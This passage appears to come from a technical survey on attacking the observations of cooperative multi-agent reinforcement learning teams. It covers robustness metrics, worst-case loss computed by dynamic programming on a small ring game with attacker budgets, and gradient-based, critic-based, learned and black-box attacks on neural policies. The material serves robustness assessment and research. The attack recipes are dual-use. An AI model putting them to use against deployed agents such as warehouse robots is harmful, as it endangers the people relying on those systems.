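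The 54% compares two policies that are both under attack, so it doesn't measure the loss due to the attack either. The MAPPO policy scored −37.62 without an attack and −109.26 with one, a loss of 71.64 points. The fraction kept would be $-109.26/-37.62$, or 290%, which makes no sense for a score that fell. In another task, physical deception, the score of a different standard method fell from 3.03 to −0.95, and the same formula gives −31% as the share of reward kept.

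*WMAttack* (2026), which attacks single agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, divides the loss by the size of the unattacked return plus one:

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi,\chi)}{|J(\pi)| + 1}.$$

This prevents division by zero and gives harmful attacks a positive score even when returns are negative. However, the score still depends on where zero is set, and now also on the units. If an attack reduces a return of 1 euro to zero, the score is 0.5 when the return is measured in euros and 0.99 when it is measured in cents.

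A better solution is to choose a meaningful reference return $J_{\text{ref}}$ and measure everything from there:

$$\frac{J(\pi,\chi) - J_{\text{ref}}}{J(\pi) - J_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Adding a constant to all returns, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves this fraction unchanged. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the return of an untrained policy as its reference when comparing training settings. The same reference works for attacks, where the fraction is the share of the benefit of training that survives. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead sets attack strength on a scale between the worst-case return and the unattacked return.

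The measured loss still depends on the reference point. In the two-state game, a team that acts at random is worth 50. When agent 2 perceives random states, the optimal team's value falls by half to 50, so it loses 50% measured from zero and 100% measured from the random team. Under constant swapping, it does worse than the random team. Both ways of measuring the loss are correct, so a report should give the raw returns as well as any percentage.

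### Why the true loss may be larger

An attack in an experiment shows that the loss can be at least that large, but the worst-case loss may be far larger.

The gap can be very large if the adversary was built for a different policy. In the two-state game, an adversary that always deceives agent 2 causes the worst-case loss of 100 against the first policy. It causes no loss against the mirror-image policy, whose worst-case loss is also 100. Someone who tested both teams with this adversary alone would wrongly conclude that only the first is vulnerable.

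The exchange-target result raises the same problem. Han and colleagues trained their adversary together with their own policy and then used it against the other policies. The MAPPO policy's loss of 71.64 points is therefore a lower bound, and an adversary trained against that policy might cause a larger loss. Their own policy's score may also be too high, because the policy trained against this adversary and a new one might find weaknesses that the first had missed. The first problem understates their policy's advantage and the second overstates it, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

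In single-agent research, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that some methods presented as robust were not robust to stronger attacks, including those by adversaries trained with reinforcement learning. Andam and colleagues responded in their 2026 paper by testing policies against a large and varied population of attackers that adapt to the policy. This takes a lot of computation, but a comparison between policies means little without it.

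A more thorough search for false observations doesn't always do more harm. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, an attack that calculates each false observation in a single step cut the success rate to 2.5% at $\epsilon = 0.2$. A search with ten smaller steps, repeated from five random starting points, only cut it to 72.5% at the same $\epsilon$. Both attacks look for an observation that makes a robot abandon its preferred action, and an attack that is better at this may not be better at making the team fail. It therefore makes sense to run several attacks and report the lowest return. An average can hide the worst result. The same robots had a mean success rate of 73.3% over 21 attack settings, despite the 2.5% under the single-step attack.

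A larger $\epsilon$ only adds to the admissible set, so it can't reduce the worst-case loss. If the measured harm peaks and then falls as $\epsilon$ grows, the search is missing stronger attacks that are available. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that its attacks on two or three victims raised safety costs most at an $\epsilon$ of about 0.06, and less at larger values.

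Certification approaches the worst case from the other side. It calculates a return that the agents are guaranteed to exceed or equal under every permitted attack, as *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) sets out to do. If $J_{\text{cert}}$ is that guarantee, then

$$J_{\text{cert}} \le J_{\text{wc}}(\pi) \le J(\pi,\chi).$$

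The assessor knows the worst-case value fairly well when the two outer numbers are close. If they are far apart, either the attack is weak or the guarantee is too conservative, and the assessor can't tell which from the numbers alone.

### Harm that comes later

In the two-state game, the team loses reward immediately after each mistake. In other games, a mistake can reduce reward only later, and a short test will miss the loss. Suppose a robot delivers a shelf every 10 steps, and a false battery reading at the start makes it skip its only chance to recharge. It works normally until it stops for good after step 60. A 50-step test shows no loss, but over 500 steps the robot delivers 6 shelves instead of 50.

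If the attack lasts for $T$ steps, the total loss splits into two parts:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(r_t - r_t^{\chi}\right)\right] + \gamma^T\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_\pi(s_T) - V_\pi(s_T^{\chi})\right].$$

The superscript $\chi$ marks the rewards and states under attack. The first part is the reward lost during the attack. The second is the damage that remains because the attack has left the environment in a worse state. A test that stops at step $T$ misses this second part. The 25-step episodes of Han and colleagues are long enough for agents to reach a nearby landmark, but their results would be of little use for judging a fleet that runs all day. Discounting can also hide late damage. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a point of reward lost 500 steps from now counts for less than 1% of its full value.

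*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures recovery separately, by starting a new episode in the state where the attack left the agents and letting them continue undisturbed. In one test, two simulated quadrotors under attack reached roughly the right places but kept drifting off their exact goals. Once the attack stopped, they flew to their goals normally, so very little of the harm lasted. An attack that grounded the quadrotors could cause the same loss of reward during the attack but a far larger loss overall.

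### Too few runs and a weak random control

Neural-network training involves chance, so two runs of the same method can produce policies with very different weaknesses. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, three runs of the final training stage gave success rates of 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2% under the most damaging attack. The average is 77.5%, but with only three runs, a conventional 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 92%. That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty because all three runs started from the same earlier policy. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains each of its policies five times and attacks all five versions. More test episodes can't replace more training runs, since they only measure the same policy more precisely.

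If the reward estimates are noisy, the lowest result from many attacks is likely to be partly bad luck, so using it tends to overstate the loss. The assessor can avoid this bias by choosing the worst attack on one set of episodes and measuring the loss it causes on another.

A random-noise control is informative only if it uses the whole perturbation budget, $\epsilon$. According to the 2025 paper by Andam and colleagues, most earlier studies of teams drew their noise from a uniform or normal distribution. Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ changes each coordinate by only $\epsilon/2$ on average, while a targeted attack often uses the full $\epsilon$. The attack may then reduce reward more just because its changes are larger, rather than because they are targeted. Andam and colleagues add a control that changes every coordinate by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down at random.

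In the exchange-target task, random noise reduced the MAPPO policy's score from −37.62 to −86.51, a loss of 48.89 points. That is 68% of the 71.64 points lost under the trained adversary. The noise and the adversary had the same maximum error, but most of the noise was well below it, so full-sized noise might have accounted for even more of the loss. Without the random-noise control, a reader could have credited the whole loss to the adversary's skill.

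### When reward is not what matters

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, whose attacks aim to break safety limits without reducing the reward, counts unsafe behaviour as a separate cost. It reports both the fall in reward and the rise in cost:

$$\Delta_R = J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi,\chi), \qquad \Delta_C = J_C(\pi,\chi) - J_C(\pi).$$

In one experiment, six agents controlled simulated robotic hands that had to turn objects. The agents had learned with MAPPO-Lag, a version of MAPPO that penalises unsafe behaviour. Without an attack they earned 618.7 points at a safety cost of 0. When the attacker falsified the observations of three agents, the reward rose slightly to 626.6 and the cost rose to 21.4. Random noise had almost the opposite effect, with a reward of 597.4 and a cost of 0. Judged by lost reward, the noise was the more harmful of the two and the attack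 was a small improvement. (The reward differences are small compared with the reported spread of about 40 points, but the safety cost clearly rose.)

If reward and safety are combined into a single score, whether the attack counts as harmful depends on the weight given to safety. When the score is the reward minus $\lambda$ times the safety cost, the attack counts as harmful only if $\lambda$ is above 0.37. Reporting the two changes separately is more informative and lets the reader decide how much safety is worth.

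Safety costs also need to be compared with a random control. For agents trained by another method, MACPO, the same attack on three victims raised the cost from 66.1 to 129.8, while random noise raised it to 128.8. Nearly all of the increase would therefore have happened without targeting. For the MAPPO-Lag agents, targeting was responsible for the entire increase.

An attack can also affect the success rate and the reward by different amounts. In the StarCraft experiments of Lin and colleagues, the team that lost every battle under attack still kept 47% of its usual reward. If success means finishing before a deadline, an attack that delays every robot but lets them all arrive in time leaves the success rate at 100%, even if the robots lose reward for every extra step.

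## Computing the worst false states exactly

An attack tested in an experiment gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. An assessor who knows the rules of a small game can calculate the worst-case loss exactly, along with the false states that cause it.

### The adversary's decision problem

An agent with a fixed policy maps each perceived state to action probabilities, so the adversary can treat the agents as part of the environment. The adversary observes the true state and chooses what each victim perceives, and the environment returns a reward and a new true state. The adversary's problem is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process.

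Zhang and colleagues proved this for a single victim in 2020, and Han and colleagues extended the proof to teams. The process that Han and colleagues construct has the same states and discount factor as the original game. Each of its actions is a joint perceived state $\hat{s}$, with one entry per agent. The adversary's reward and transition rule are

$$\hat{r}(s,\hat{s}) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, r(s,a), \qquad \hat{P}(s' \mid s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, P(s' \mid s,a).$$

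Both formulas average over the actions the agents might take when they perceive $\hat{s}$. The minus sign means the adversary gains whatever the team loses. In the two-state game, the adversary gets a reward of −1 for showing agent 2 the true state and 0 for showing it the wrong one, so the adversary always shows the wrong state.

A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a policy that is best from every starting state. A worst adversary therefore exists for any fixed joint policy. It doesn't need to randomise, because an average over several false states can't be lower than the result of the most harmful one. The worst-case value satisfies

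$$\bar{V}_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in \mathcal{B}_s} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \bar{V}_\pi(s') \Big],$$

where $\mathcal{B}_s$ contains every joint perceived state that the admissible sets allow.

Value iteration is a standard way to solve this equation. The assessor starts with a value of 0 for every state, calculates the right-hand side, puts the results back in and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds are enough to cut the error to 1% of its original size.

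### The meta-MDP

McMahan and colleagues give a more general construction, called a meta-MDP (Markov decision process), for attackers who can tamper with any combination of the true state, the observation, the action and the reward. It splits each time step into four smaller steps, one for each chance to interfere, and the attacker's state records what has happened so far within the current time step. The attacker receives its reward only at the last of the four. Each smaller step has a discount factor of $\gamma^{1/4}$, so the four together discount by $\gamma$. A pure perception attack is the special case in which the attacker can change only the observation.

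The attacker's reward can also be something other than the victim's loss, such as 1 whenever the victim takes an action the attacker wants.

The meta-MDP is not much larger than the original problem. For one agent on a grid of 100 squares with five possible moves, it has at most $100 + 100^2 + 100^2 \times 5 = 60{,}100$ states if the attacker does not change rewards. McMahan and colleagues conclude that an attacker who knows the game and the victim's policy can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An attacker who knows neither can learn an optimal attack by trial and error from a polynomial number of interactions, if the victim keeps the same policy across episodes.

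The construction also works for a victim that remembers past observations, but the attacker's state must then include the victim's memory. With 100 possible observations, a memory of the last three can take a million values.

### Why the number of victims matters

McMahan and colleagues note that their results also hold for several victims, which the attacker can treat as one victim with a large action space. If the game has $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and the attacker can show any of them to each of $n$ victims, there are $|\mathcal{S}|^n$ joint false states to choose from. With 100 states, there are 100 options for one victim, a million for three and ten billion for five, and the attacker has to compare them in every true state. The polynomial-time result doesn't avoid this growth, because it measures time against the full description of the game, which lists every joint action and so also grows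 exponentially with the number of victims.

If the victims' policies are deterministic, all false states that lead to the same action are interchangeable, so the attacker only has to compare joint actions. Five victims with five moves each have 3,125 of these, however many states there are. The attacker can also solve a separate problem for each victim if each victim's rewards and movements depend only on its own state and action, as in the model of Lu and colleagues, and there is no common budget. The exponential growth comes from links between the victims, through either the game or the attacker's budget.

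Choosing which agents to attack is also hard. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 victims from 100 agents. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that finding the best group is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem, which is to pick a fixed number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. Each agent corresponds to a set, and attacking it destroys the reward attached to the elements in that set. Two agents that each look important may cover mostly the same elements, so picking the most damaging agents one at a time can give a poor group.

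### Working backwards on a ring

In 2023, Lu and colleagues calculated optimal attacks on a game small enough to follow by hand. Two victims move among three locations on a ring, numbered 0, 1 and 2, for five steps. At each step, a victim can choose to go left, go right or stay. If it chooses a direction, it moves that way with probability 0.8 and the opposite way with probability 0.2. If it chooses to stay, it remains in place with probability 0.8 and slips to each neighbouring location with probability 0.1.

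The 2023 paper gives no reward table, but the 2025 camouflage paper by Lu and colleagues gives one for a ring with the same movement rules:

| From | To 0 | To 1 | To 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 |

Lu and colleagues use dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the game and works backwards through the two halves of each time step:

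1. After the last step there is no more reward to earn, so the value is 0 everywhere.
2. For the victims' half-step, the method takes every combination of true and perceived locations. It adds the expected reward of the victims' next move to the value of the locations where that move may take them.
3. For the attackers' half-step, it compares the available attacks at each combination of true locations and keeps the one with the lowest result.
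4. It then goes back one time step and repeats the two half-steps until it reaches the start.

Without a budget, the two victims are separate problems, so it is enough to consider one. Let $W_k(s)$ be the lowest expected reward that the attackers can leave a victim at location $s$ with $k$ steps to go, and $\pi_k$ the victim's policy at that point. Then $W_0(s) = 0$ and

$$W_k(s) = \min_{\hat{s}} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi_k(\hat{s})) \big[ R(s,s') + W_{k-1}(s') \big],$$

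where $R(s,s')$ is the table's reward for going from $s$ to $s'$.

Take right to mean +1, so that it leads from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 back to 0. In the last step, a victim at location 0 expects:

- $0.8 \times 10.6 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 8.68$ for going right;
- $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times 10.6 = 2.92$ for going left;
- $0.8 \times 3.0 + 0.1 \times 10.6 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 3.56$ for staying.

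It therefore goes right. The same calculation makes it go left at location 1 and stay at location 2. A victim that perceives location 0 goes right wherever it really is, so by choosing the perceived location the attackers choose the action:

| True location | Perceives 0, goes right | Perceives 1, goes left | Perceives 2, stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.68 | 2.92 | 3.56 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 1.80 |
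| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 9.38 |

Without an attack, the victim's expected reward is 8.68 points at location 0, 8.00 at location 1 and 9.38 at location 2. The worst false perceptions are location 1 when the victim is at 0, location 2 when it is at 1, and location 1 when it is at 2. They reduce its expected reward to 2.92, 1.80 and 0.20 points, respectively. If the victim is equally likely to be at each location, it keeps 19% of its expected reward.

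With two steps left, the victim's policy is the same but the best attack is different. At location 1, showing the victim location 2 still does the most immediate harm. It makes the victim stay, however, and location 1 is a worse place for the attackers to have it than location 2, where they can hold it to 0.20 points in the last step. Showing it location 0 sends it right, towards location 2:

$$\text{show 2: } 1.80 + 0.8(1.80) + 0.1(2.92) + 0.1(0.20) = 3.55,$$
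$$\text{show 0: } 2.00 + 0.8(0.20) + 0.2(2.92) = 2.74.$$

The attackers give up 0.2 points of damage now to do more later. *SAJA* (2025), which attacks states and actions together, describes how an attacker could do the same on a larger scale, passing up immediate damage to lure agents into a trap. The paper calls the globally optimal attack intractable and instead optimises the attack one step at a time. At each step, the attacker searches for the false state that minimises the victims' Q-value, an estimate of all the reward still to come after an action.

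Attackers who minimise a perfect Q-value can still choose the wrong false state if that Q-value is calculated for a victim who acts undisturbed from the next step on. On the ring, at location 1 with two steps left, such a Q-value is 10.01 for staying and 11.24 for going right. An attack that minimised it would show the victim location 2 and leave 3.55 points instead of 2.74.

### A budget for the whole episode

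So far the attackers could strike at every step. Suppose instead that an attacker's budget lets it deceive one victim only once in the last two steps:

| True location | No attack | One attack | Attacks at both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.96 | 10.16 (wait) | 3.44 (show 1 first) |
| 1 | 16.82 | 10.01 (show 2 now) | 2.74 (show 0 first) |
| 2 | 18.55 | 8.34 (show 1 now) | 2.22 (show 1 first) |

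At location 0 the attacker should wait, because the victim will probably go to location 1, where a false perception reduces its reward more. Attacking immediately would leave the victim with 12.02 points instead of 10.16. At location 1, even the choice of false state depends on the budget. An attacker with one attack should show location 2, and an attacker with two should show location 0 first.

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) considers attackers who overwrite agents' actions. It proves that if no budget or other constraint links the steps, an attack based only on the time, the true state and the agents' planned actions can do as much harm as any attack that uses the full history.

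For the episode budget, Lu and colleagues use the enlarged state $\sigma_t = (\mathbf{s}_{a,t}, \mathbf{s}_{d,t}, \mathbf{b}_t)$, which consists of the victims' true locations, their perceived locations and each attacker's unspent budget. An attack specifies a target perception for each victim and which attackers take part, and the method considers only attacks that fit within their unspent budgets. In the experiment, each attacker starts with 10 units and all costs are whole numbers, so there are 121 combinations of unspent budgets. With 9 combinations of true locations and 9 of perceived locations, that makes 9,801 enlarged states. A computer can compare all the attacks almost instantly because there are at most 144.

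The method becomes much slower when the costs aren't small whole numbers, because almost every sequence of attacks can then leave a different amount of budget remaining. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when total cost must never exceed a budget, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general. If the total may go slightly over budget, the paper's algorithms run in polynomial time under mild conditions on the costs. This is often good enough for an assessor, since real attack budgets are rough guesses.

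### A budget refilled at every step

If the budget refills at every step, the state doesn't need to include it. The attackers still have to divide their resources among the victims. Let $x_{ij}$ be the amount that attacker $j$ spends on victim $i$, and $b_j$ the attacker's budget. At each combination of true locations, Lu and colleagues choose the amounts that minimise

$$\sum_k P(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{s}_a, \sigma^k)\, V(\sigma^k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le b_j, \quad x_{ij} \ge 0.$$

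The sum runs over every combination of perceived locations $\sigma^k$ that the attack might produce, with each value $V(\sigma^k)$ weighted by the probability of that combination. The backward calculation then uses this sum as the value of the attackers' half-step.

In their experiment, the chance of deceiving victim $i$ is the total of $x_{ij}/C(i,j)$ over the attackers, up to a limit of 1. The difficulty $C(i,j)$ is the cube of the distance between attacker and victim, plus 0.0001. The 2023 paper prints this chance as

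$$\max\Big\{\sum_j x_{ij}/C(i,j),\; 1\Big\},$$

which must be a mistake. Read literally, it gives an attacker who spends nothing a 100% chance of success, and one who spends a lot a chance above 100%. The accompanying text describes a probability that grows until it reaches 1, which requires "min" in place of "max". The 2024 camouflage paper by Lu and colleagues repeats the "max" in a similar formula, while the 2025 version has "min". Anyone reimplementing the method should use "min".

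In the experiment, attacker 1 sits at location 0 with a budget of 0.8 per step, and attacker 2 sits at location 2 with a budget of 0.5. Each can deceive a victim at its own location using almost none of its budget. Location 1 is one step from both attackers, so deceiving a victim there with certainty takes about 1 unit. Their combined budget of 1.3 units is enough to do this to one victim but not two, so the budget limits the attack only when both victims are at location 1.

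In that case, with one step left and the 2025 reward table, each victim expects 8.00 points if it sees correctly. If the attack succeeds, the victim perceives one of the two wrong locations at random and expects 1.90, a loss of 6.10. At most, the attackers can cut the two victims' expected total from 16 to $16 - 1.3 \times 6.10 = 8.07$ points, and any division that wastes nothing achieves this. Earlier in the game, the division can matter because it affects how likely the victims are to meet at location 1 again.

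### Results over five steps

Lu and colleagues found that, with the episode budget, victims of the optimal attack earned about 51% of the reward they earned with no attack and 61% of what they earned under a random attack. With the refilled budget, those figures were about 28% and 52%.

These figures imply that the random attack left about 84% ($0.51/0.61$) of the unattacked reward with the episode budget and about 54% ($0.28/0.52$) with the refilled budget.

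| | Episode budget | Refilled budget |
|---|---|---|
| Reward left by the random attack | 84% | 54% |
| Reward left by the optimal attack | 51% | 28% |
| Loss from the random attack | 16 points | 46 points |
| Further loss from optimising | 33 points | 26 points |

The points are percentage points of the unattacked reward. The original figures are rounded, so the derived ones could be off by one or two points. Optimising caused about two-thirds of the loss with the episode budget but only about a third with the refilled budget.

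The attacks differ between the two budget types, so the results do not show that refilled budgets are more dangerous. With the episode budget, the attackers aim for particular false locations. With the refilled budget, a deceived victim perceives a random wrong location under both the optimal and the random attack, so optimising improves only how the attackers' budgets are divided between the victims. The random attack with the refilled budget gives all of attacker 1's budget to one victim, chosen at random, and all of attacker 2's to the other. This is often wasteful because it can assign each attacker the victim next to the other attacker.

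The episode budget also hardly limited the attackers. Each had 10 units, and attacking one victim once used between 1 and 3, depending on the pair, so the attackers had enough to target both victims at all five steps. If those attacks had always succeeded, the result would have been the same as with an unlimited budget. On the 2025 reward table, an unlimited attack over five steps reduces a victim's expected reward, averaged over the three starting locations, from 43.9 to 7.0 points, or 16% of its original value. The 51% is much higher, probably because many attacks failed or the rewards were different. The paper gives neither the rewards nor the chance of success for this experiment, so it's unclear which.

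The 28% is easier to check. Applying the refilled-budget rules to the 2025 table leaves between 22% and 30% of the reward, depending on where the victims start, which is consistent with the reported figure. In their camouflage papers, Lu and colleagues report about 33% for an unlimited perception attack on the ring. That figure is less consistent, since an unlimited attack should leave less reward than a limited one in the same game.

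### What the calculation takes for granted

These calculations assume that the attacker knows the game and the victims' policies. The attackers that Andam and colleagues study know far too little to use dynamic programming. An attacker who can't see the true state has a harder problem even if it knows everything else, because it must work with probabilities over the possible states. An assessor who owns the agents has their policies, so these requirements are less of an obstacle.

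Lu and colleagues also assume that the victims never suspect an attack. This favors the attackers on the ring. A victim at location 0 that perceives location 1 goes left and expects a reward of 10.0 or 0.0. It receives 1.0 or 10.6, neither of which is possible for that move from location 1. If the victim compared its reward with the table, it would know after one step that something was wrong. According to *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026), Franzmeyer and colleagues (2023) studied "illusory attacks", which must stay within a limit on detectability. Such a limit can rule out the most damaging false states, so the loss calculated for unsuspecting victims may be too high for victims that check.

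Size is the most serious restriction. The ring has only two victims, three locations and five steps. Five robots on a floor of 100 squares have ten billion combinations of true positions, and the calculation also has to cover the false ones. No computer could fill in the whole table for a realistic warehouse unless the robots' tasks are separate enough to analyse one at a time.

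## Finding damaging false observations for neural-network policies

In one of the StarCraft tasks that Andam and colleagues use, 27 agents each receive an observation of 285 numbers. An attacker who can falsify all of them has to choose 7,695 numbers at every step, which is too many for a method that fills in a table of states, so assessors use approximate searches for teams of this size. Any attack they find gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and how close it is to that loss depends largely on what the search optimizes.

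### Changing the action as much as possible

The simplest objective ignores reward. The attacker looks for the false observation $\hat{o}$ within the permitted distance of the real observation $o$ that changes the victim's action probabilities most:

$$\max_{\hat{o}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{o})\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Zhang and colleagues used this objective in 2020, and the attack is now usually called maximal action difference (MAD). Andam and colleagues' white-box attack is similar, but minimises the probability of the action the victim would normally prefer.

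The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker calculates how the objective $F$ responds to each number in the observation, moves every number a small step $\alpha$ in the more harmful direction, and pulls back any number that has left the permitted range:

$$\hat{o}_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\hat{o}_k + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla F(\hat{o}_k)\big).$$

Andam and colleagues take ten steps of size $\epsilon/10$, just enough to reach the edge of the range. With the MAD objective, the search has to start slightly away from the real observation, because the divergence is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero.

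This attack requires the policy's weights, or a good copy of the policy, but no knowledge of the reward or of how the environment works. However, a large change in action can be harmless. For example, a robot that passes a pillar on the left instead of the right has changed its action completely but may lose no reward.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares MAD with random noise at an $\epsilon$ of 0.06 in its task with six agents and simulated hands, using four training methods and one, two or three victims. Noise left the team with less reward than MAD in 7 of the 12 comparisons. With three victims, noise reduced the team's reward by 3% to 8%, and MAD reduced it by 1% to 4%. These differences are small next to the reported spreads, so they don't show that noise is more harmful. But there is also no sign that maximising the change in action, as MAD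 does, reduced the reward more than noise did.

### Minimising the predicted reward

Many training methods also produce a critic, a network that estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ the team can expect after taking joint action $a$ in true state $s$. An attacker with the critic can judge false observations by their consequences:

$$\min_{\hat{o}}\; Q\big(s, \pi(\hat{o})\big),$$

where $\pi(\hat{o})$ stands for the actions the agents take given what they perceive. The attacker needs the true state, the policy and the critic. Agents usually need the critic only during training, so an intruder may not find one on a deployed robot. The team's owner will normally have it.

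A critic trained on normal play estimates future reward as if the agents will see correctly from the next step on, which is the mistake described in the ring example. The attack is the first round of policy iteration, a standard method for solving Markov decision processes. With an exact critic, it never increases the agents' expected reward, but it may do much less harm than the worst-case attack. To continue, the attacker would estimate a new critic for the agents under the current attack, use it to choose new false observations, and repeat. In a finite game with exact critics, this process ends at the worst-case value.

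Real critics are inexact, and attacks push the agents into situations that were rare in training, where the critic's estimates are likely to be poor. A search for the lowest prediction will then tend to pick actions whose value the critic greatly underestimates.

### Learning an adversary

An attacker can also train a neural network to solve the adversary's problem by reinforcement learning, since the problem is a Markov decision process. The network learns from whole episodes, so it can find attacks that do nothing at first but cause serious harm later.

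The attacker doesn't need the policy's weights or a critic, but does need to run the agents through many episodes and measure their reward. The main difficulty is that the adversary has to learn 7,695 outputs by trial and error, so it may settle on a poor attack that does less harm than a greedy search that ignores the future. A high return under a learned adversary may therefore mean that the agents are robust, or only that the adversary needed more training.

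### Choosing a harmful action first

Agents usually have far fewer actions than possible observations. In the StarCraft task 10m_vs_11m, an agent observes 105 numbers but has only 17 actions. An attacker can therefore learn which action would do the most harm over the rest of the episode, then search for an observation that makes the agent take it. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that the single-agent method PA-AD improved on earlier learned adversaries in this way. Lin and colleagues had applied the same two stages to teams in 2020.

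For the second stage, *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* minimises

$$\|o - \hat{o}\| + \max\Big(\max_{a \neq \tilde{a}} Z(a \mid \hat{o}) - Z(\tilde{a} \mid \hat{o}),\; 0\Big).$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is the action the attacker wants, and $Z$ is the score the policy network gives an action before turning the scores into probabilities. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls to zero once $\tilde{a}$ has the highest score.

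The two stages can conflict, because the most harmful action may be one that no permitted observation can induce. The attacker would then do better to target a less harmful action that it can induce. The method in the adaptive-perturbation paper addresses this during training by giving the victim the false observation and rewarding the attacker for what the team then loses. The attacker therefore gets little reward for targeting an action it can't induce.

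Teammates may also compensate for a victim's mistake, for instance by braking when a misled robot swerves into their aisle. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* builds this into the first stage, where it selects the victims' target actions $a_{\mathcal{M}}$ by solving

$$\max_{a_{\mathcal{M}}} \min_{\nu}\; Q\big(s, a_{\mathcal{M}}, a_{\mathcal{U}} + \nu\big).$$

Here $\nu$ is a limited correction to the actions $a_{\mathcal{U}}$ that the other agents would normally take. In one version of the attack, $Q$ predicts the safety cost, so the attacker looks for actions that remain dangerous even if the others respond well. With three victims trained by MAPPO-Lag, this attack raised the safety cost to 21.4, compared with 18.6 for an attack that didn't account for the teammates' response. To reduce reward instead, an attacker could use the same formula with a critic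 that predicts lost reward.

### Choosing the victim and the moment

An attacker that can deceive only one agent at a time also has to choose which one. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, one network chooses a victim based on the true state, and another chooses the harmful action for that victim. The victim can change at every step. The attacker trains both networks by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the negative of the team's. Splitting the choice in two makes it easier to learn, because 27 agents with 36 actions each give 972 combinations of victim and action.

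So that it doesn't need the policies' weights, the attacker trains an imitation of each agent on recorded observations and actions. It then finds a false observation that fools the imitation and relies on it to fool the original too. The attacker still needs to train in the victims' environment, use their reward, and read the true state during the attack.

If the attacker can attack at only some of the steps, a simple rule would be to attack whenever the predicted loss exceeds a fixed threshold, but this can waste attacks early or leave some unused.

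### Attacking without a copy of the policy

Andam and colleagues' two low-knowledge attackers see neither actions nor rewards, so they can't use any of these objectives. Instead, they try to make the agents disagree.

The attacker who can read observations trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation from those of its teammates. When all the agents perceive the same situation correctly, the predictions are fairly accurate. The attacker then uses PGD to find false observations that make the prediction error as large as possible:

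$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big\| f(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\|^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of agents, $\delta_i$ is the change to agent $i$'s observation, and $o_{-i}$ contains the observations of the other agents. Andam and colleagues call this the Misalign attack. They found that observations from as few as 1,000 steps were enough to train $f$.

The attacker who can't read anything pushes the agents' observations in perpendicular directions. It takes the directions from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular to each other. For three agents with four numbers each, the changes could be

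$$\epsilon\,(1,1,1,1), \quad \epsilon\,(1,-1,1,-1), \quad \epsilon\,(1,1,-1,-1).$$

Every number changes by the full $\epsilon$, so this Hadamard attack uses the whole budget. The construction only works for lengths that are powers of two, so the attacker leaves any remaining numbers unchanged.

| Objective | What the attacker needs | How it can miss the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Change the action | Policy weights or a copy | The new action may be harmless |
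| Lower the predicted reward | Policy weights or a copy, a critic, the true state | The critic may be wrong or assume that the attack is about to stop |
| Learn an adversary | Many episodes with the agents, their reward, the true state | Training may settle on a poor attack |
| Choose an action, then an observation | A way to find harmful actions, plus policy weights or a copy | The attacker may be unable to induce the action |
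| Create disagreement | Observations, or nothing from the agents | The agents may disagree about something unimportant |

### The experiments of Han and colleagues

An early reference point for teams comes from Han and colleagues, who used particle environments, in which agents move around a flat world with a few landmarks. They chose four tasks:

- in cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks without colliding;
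- in exchange target, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other knows;
- in keep-away, an agent tries to reach a landmark while an opponent pushes it away;
- in physical deception, two agents try to reach a target landmark without revealing to an opponent which one it is.

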